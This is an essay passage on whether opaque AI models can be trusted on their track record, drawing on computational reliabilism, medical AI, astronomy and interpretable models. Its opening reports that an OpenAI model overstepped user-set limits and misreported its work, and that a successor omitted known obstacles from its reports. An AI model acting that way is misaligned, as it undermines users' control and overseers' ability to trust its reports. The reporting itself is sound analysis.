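OpenAI met this problem soon after it released GPT-6 Astra. Its intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was less prone to what the company calls laziness, or stopping before a task is done. But it was worse at staying within the limits users set and at reporting what it had done, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and having it persist when a task gets difficult. OpenAI cancelled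 the release but still had to investigate what had caused the decline, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released and did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

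## Whether an opaque model can be trusted on its record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century without being sure why it works. If good results justify using these drugs, they may also justify using a model whose workings nobody understands, even when its developers can't trace its faults to their causes. If this objection is right, people can judge a model adequately even though they have only its outputs to go on.

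### Reliability without inspection

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) develops the objection for computer simulations. It starts from a sceptical argument: people are justified in believing a result only if they can check the steps that led to it, nobody can check all the steps of a large simulation, so nobody is justified in believing its predictions.

They reject the first premise and instead use process reliabilism, a theory of the philosopher Alvin Goldman. According to Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In his example, someone who gets a good cup from a reliable espresso machine can expect another tomorrow without knowing how the machine works, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

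Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. It has three premises:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process.
2. A computation can be reliable even if nobody can follow its steps.
3. People can establish that it is reliable from evidence outside the computation.

People can be justified in believing the results of an opaque computation if, among other conditions, the computation is reliable. Reliability is the hardest of these conditions to establish, because an unreliable process can also produce a correct result. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for it. Developers can check the program against its mathematical model and its results against measurements. They can also compare models that rest on different assumptions, use techniques that have worked before, and consult experts, although expert judgement is weak evidence by itself.

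Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy show how comparing models can help. One simulated individual people, and the other whole local populations. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak were close, but the share of people infected was 5% to 10% higher in the second. The predicted timing therefore probably doesn't depend on how either simulation simplifies people's contacts. However, both used the same starting conditions, so an error in those could have made both predictions wrong.

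Each source of evidence must also be reliable. A simulation that is supposed to start from a random arrangement of households is unreliable if its random-number generator isn't random. Durán and Formanek want reasons to trust each source and whatever that source relies on, but admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. For a language model, some of these sources are opaque too. For example, OpenAI's estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra misbehaves depends on a monitor that is another language model.

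In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning. He stresses that reliability is a tendency, and that a good track record is only evidence of it. He also wants a model to fit established knowledge and survive debate and testing by other researchers.

Durán's main example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. On about 1,850 identity photographs, it reached an AUC of 0.954, which means that it gave a random criminal a higher score than a random non-criminal about 95% of the time. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that the researchers still had no justification for judging anyone a criminal by their face. Who counts as a criminal depends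 on laws and social conditions, and the network was not based on anything known about the causes of crime.

A model may also be reliable only in some places. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, IBM's software for recommending cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its results matched those of local doctors. The software may still have been right where it disagreed with them, but its American record wasn't enough to tell. Computational reliabilism therefore requires much more than a high test score.

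### Accuracy and explanation in medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should not insist on models they can explain. He begins with why people expect explanations from experts. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand, because engineers know the relevant causes well enough to calculate their effects.

Medicine's knowledge of causes is much less complete, and its explanations have often been wrong. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more breast tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed more lung cancer and died more often than those who didn't take the supplements. London concludes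 that careful testing is often a better guide than a plausible explanation.

He adds that doctors' own decisions are often opaque. They adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways that no trial has tested, and equally qualified doctors may disagree. London also says in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that clinicians routinely overestimate their ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods.

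The last step of the argument is that lower accuracy can harm patients. Suppose an opaque model detects 95% of cancers and a readable one detects 90%. Among 10,000 patients with cancer, the readable model misses 500 more. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a lethal prejudice unless those models benefit patients in some other way.

He wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks for which researchers have tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, rather than have doctors trust any model with a good score. He also wants researchers to test each model on varied data, compare it with standard care in trials that measure what happens to patients, and keep checking it afterwards.

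A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows why the intended use matters. Caruana and colleagues' neural network was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This prediction was correct for the hospitals' records because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but it would have been dangerous to use it as a reason to send them home. Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight for asthma. London replies that the network was an unbiased forecast of who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision.

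The reply is right about the forecast, but reading a model can reveal a danger that a held-out test misses. Here, the test would have confirmed the low risk for asthma, because the test patients had received the same intensive care. A doctor who could read the model's weight for asthma would have questioned it at once. A trial that used the model to allocate care would also have revealed the danger, but it might have harmed some patients.

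Accuracy in a test may also differ from accuracy in use. A doctor who can't see the reason for a warning may dismiss it, so patients could do better with a slightly less accurate model that their doctor understands. London's trials could show whether they do, because they measure patients' outcomes rather than the model's score.

The analogy with drugs works best for narrow models, such as one that is used to detect a particular disease in X-rays. An approved drug has a list of uses and keeps the same composition. People ask a chatbot about almost anything, and its provider can replace the model without telling them, so a trial would cover only some of its uses and perhaps only an earlier version of the model.

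### Evidence that links a model to its subject

The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks that people often blame opacity for problems caused by what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence from outside the model that connects what it has learned to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent.

Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* compares two image classifiers that are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles and outperformed dermatologists on new images. The other predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its developers hoped it would support a theory about the origins of sexual orientation. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is relevant to whether it is cancerous. The connection between face shape and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, so researchers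 can learn much less about sexual orientation from a high score. Even the melanoma model is accurate only on white skin.

Sullivan later argues that the amount of evidence required depends on how much harm an error would do. Philosophers call this inductive risk. A model that reads handwritten digits needs a better record to read drug doses than to sort post. If it makes no mistakes in 3,000 tests, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 0.1%. A postal service may accept that, but it could mean 10 wrong doses in every 10,000, so a hospital might want 30 times as many tests.

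The harm an error could do also affects which data researchers should accept. In a study of racial bias in American police stops, the records gave each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers suggested that having someone else judge race from licence photographs might reduce errors. Wrongly finding no bias could prevent necessary reforms, which is a reason to put more effort into labelling race accurately.

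Sullivan argues that higher stakes also increase the need to look inside the model. Researchers examined the sexual-orientation classifier with saliency maps and found that it relied heavily on make-up and hairstyle, although its developers were interested in face shape. The maps helped to show that the link was missing, which is a reason not to treat inspection as unnecessary, although saliency maps can mislead. Sullivan is writing about when people can use a model to explain something, not about when it is safe to use, but the same reasoning applies to validation because a model that relies on hairstyle is likely to fail when fashions change.

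### Asteroids, black holes and knots

Astronomy is a good place to test these views, since researchers there often use opaque methods and their mistakes seldom harm anyone. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a search for asteroids in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. Researchers trained a neural network on 1,488 asteroid trails marked by volunteers. The network marked 2,487 more, of which scientists confirmed 1,701, or 68%. Even though the rest were not confirmed, nobody needed to examine how the network worked, because experts could recognise a trail and checked what it found.

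The study gives four conditions for relying on an opaque method. Its training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers must keep track of biases that their choices may introduce. They should first test the method in an area where they already have trustworthy results. If they want to use it beyond that area, its results must also agree with those of independent methods.

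One cosmology model could estimate how much matter a simulated universe contained to within about 10% from a single galaxy. Its record was excellent on simulations like those in its training data, but it failed when researchers gave it galaxies from a different set of simulations.

Black-hole imaging is harder than finding asteroids because the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, gathers incomplete data, and many different images fit the same measurements. Algorithms fill the gaps by assuming, for example, that the image is smooth. Researchers trust the bright ring because several methods with different assumptions produce it, and distrust bright spots whose position depends on the method.

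The researchers use large simulations of hot gas around a black hole to work out the physics behind the images. They compared simulations of Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, with 11 facts from observations. No standard simulation matched all 11. Six less conventional ones seemed to, but each failed at least one test when they ran it for longer. They could not tell whether the physics was incomplete, a measurement was wrong or the calculations were not precise enough.

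A learning method called PRIMO has this weakness too. It fills gaps in the telescope's data using patterns learned from 30,720 snapshots of such simulations. For the black hole in the galaxy M87, it produced an image about twice as sharp as the original. The opacity comes from the simulations, since PRIMO is not a neural network and its learning is fairly transparent. This is less worrying for M87, because a clear group of simulations matches the observations. But no independent evidence confirms the finest details, which are smaller than the telescope can resolve. Agreement with the earlier image is also weak support, because PRIMO's assumptions draw on results from the same data.

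These cases support Durán and Formanek on whether to trust a result. They also show that opacity makes a failed model harder to correct, a problem that a theory about trust leaves out. After the simulations of Sagittarius A\* failed their tests, researchers needed to know what to change, and they could not learn that from the record of failures.

Sometimes a user doesn't need to trust an opaque model at all. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* gives an example from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. A neural network predicted an algebraic property from geometric ones with an accuracy of about 78%, compared with 25% for guessing. The mathematicians then identified the three geometric properties that most affected the predictions and used them to formulate a conjecture. Only a proof can justify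 such a conjecture, so an error by the network wouldn't have made the mathematics wrong. The proofs that Claude wrote for software libraries didn't require trust in the model either, because a separate program checked every step.

A loan decision or a diagnosis is different, because people act on the output itself. According to the same study of scientific discovery, success on held-out examples is useful evidence, but less than most scientific disciplines require to justify a claim.

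### The doctor and the eyebrows

The person a model replaces is opaque too. Søgaard, who traced networks' unreadability to their size, imagines a doctor called Mary. All the patients she has seen with sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night, happened to have bushy eyebrows. Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, tells her that he breathes shallowly in his sleep, and she diagnoses sleep apnoea. He noticed her looking at his eyebrows and suspects they influenced her.

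Mary may not know why she made her diagnosis, since people's reports about their own reasons are often unreliable, and no brain scanner can recover the calculation behind it. She may also have forgotten the patients from whom she learned the habit. By contrast, a network's computations are explicit and could all be printed, and its developers can keep a complete record of its training. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people.

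Printing the network's computations would not help Eric much, since nobody could follow them all. He would learn more from a paired test, in which testers edit the eyebrows in 1,000 photographs and count how many diagnoses change. This test is much easier to run on a network than on a doctor.

The comparison is weaker when one model replaces many doctors. Suppose 1,000 doctors each see 1,000 patients, and 2% of the doctors have Mary's habit. Then 20,000 of the million patients see a doctor with the habit, and most of those who ask for a second opinion will get one from a doctor without it. If a single model sees all the patients instead, and has a 2% chance of having learned the same shortcut, the expected number of patients exposed is still 20,000, but the actual number is either zero or a million. Asking another copy of the model for a second opinion doesn't help, because the copy has the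 same habit.

Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* reports that Massachusetts General Hospital ran all of its 50,000 yearly screening mammograms through one deep-learning model. Radiologists received the results and could correct some mistakes, but a systematic error would have appeared in the results for every patient whose image triggered it.

Repetition does make an error easier to find. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the bias in hospital software because it had scored tens of thousands of patients in the same way, and a correction would reach all of them. A thousand doctors with different habits would be harder to study and retrain. Doctors' errors are also not always independent. Many surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they had accepted the same false theory.

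A test result also supports fewer conclusions about a model than about a person. A radiologist who does well in an examination on chest X-rays must have looked at them. The language model in *Mirage* beat the average radiologist on such a test even though it couldn't process images. People know from long experience what a doctor who passes an examination can usually do, but they can't assume that a model that passes has the same abilities. Søgaard accepts that a human may be preferable for reasons other than transparency, such as more robust performance or a different legal status.

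### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for serious decisions, developers should train models that people can read, and she rejects the choice between an opaque model and an opaque person. A readable model might be a short list of rules or a sum of a few scores. Training still sets its parameters, but the developers restrict its form so that people can understand it.

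Rudin does not think it is enough to explain an opaque model afterwards. A simpler model that reproduced the opaque one perfectly could replace it, but one that doesn't is wrong somewhere, and users may not know where. Even when the two models give the same answers, they may reach them differently. Suppose a program predicts new arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model that uses race could predict many of the program's scores, even though the program doesn't use race. Rudin thinks ProPublica wrongly concluded that COMPAS, a program American courts use, depends on race because a model ProPublica fitted to its scores did. Her criticism does not settle whether COMPAS's errors fall more heavily on Black defendants.

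COMPAS is also Rudin's main example of needless complexity. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests about as accurately. If staff enter each piece of information wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their COMPAS data (1 − 0.99^130). COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges are supposed to consider it separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, whereas they would see immediately that the three-rule model leaves it out.

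Rudin says that readable models, despite the usual objection, are often no less accurate than opaque ones on data in tables, where each column has a clear meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% in performance on the same data. Being able to read the results helped the researchers more than the choice of method did, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. After they corrected these, their most accurate models were simple ones.

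Other evidence on whether readable models are less accurate is mixed. Caruana and colleagues gave up some accuracy when they chose a readable model for pneumonia. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* cites particle physicists who generally expect such a trade-off, but it also cites a study of star clusters in which readable models produced catalogues about as good as the existing ones. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings large gains for images, but thinks developers can make some parts of an image model readable without losing accuracy.

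Readable models take more specialist work to build, and companies have less reason to sell them, because a firm that charges for each prediction would have trouble charging for three rules that anyone can copy. Readability also doesn't guarantee a good result. Amsterdam's Smart Check was readable, but its labels and its changing population still caused problems.

Nobody knows how to build a readable replacement for a current language model. Rudin's approach works best when a few inputs are enough and each means something by itself, like age or the number of past crimes. A language model has to handle almost any text, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. No one has found a short set of rules for doing this well, and high performance has so far required very large models. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools partially describe these models but don't produce smaller ones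 that could replace them.

An organisation may still be able to avoid using a language model for a particular decision. A lender with a table of incomes and repayments can use a short scoring rule, which a language model can help write. Its staff can read and test the rule, so they don't have to trust the model. This won't work for summarising contracts or answering patients' questions, because there is no short rule to read. For those tasks, the organisation has to rely on the model's record, and on someone to check the answers where a mistake would be serious.
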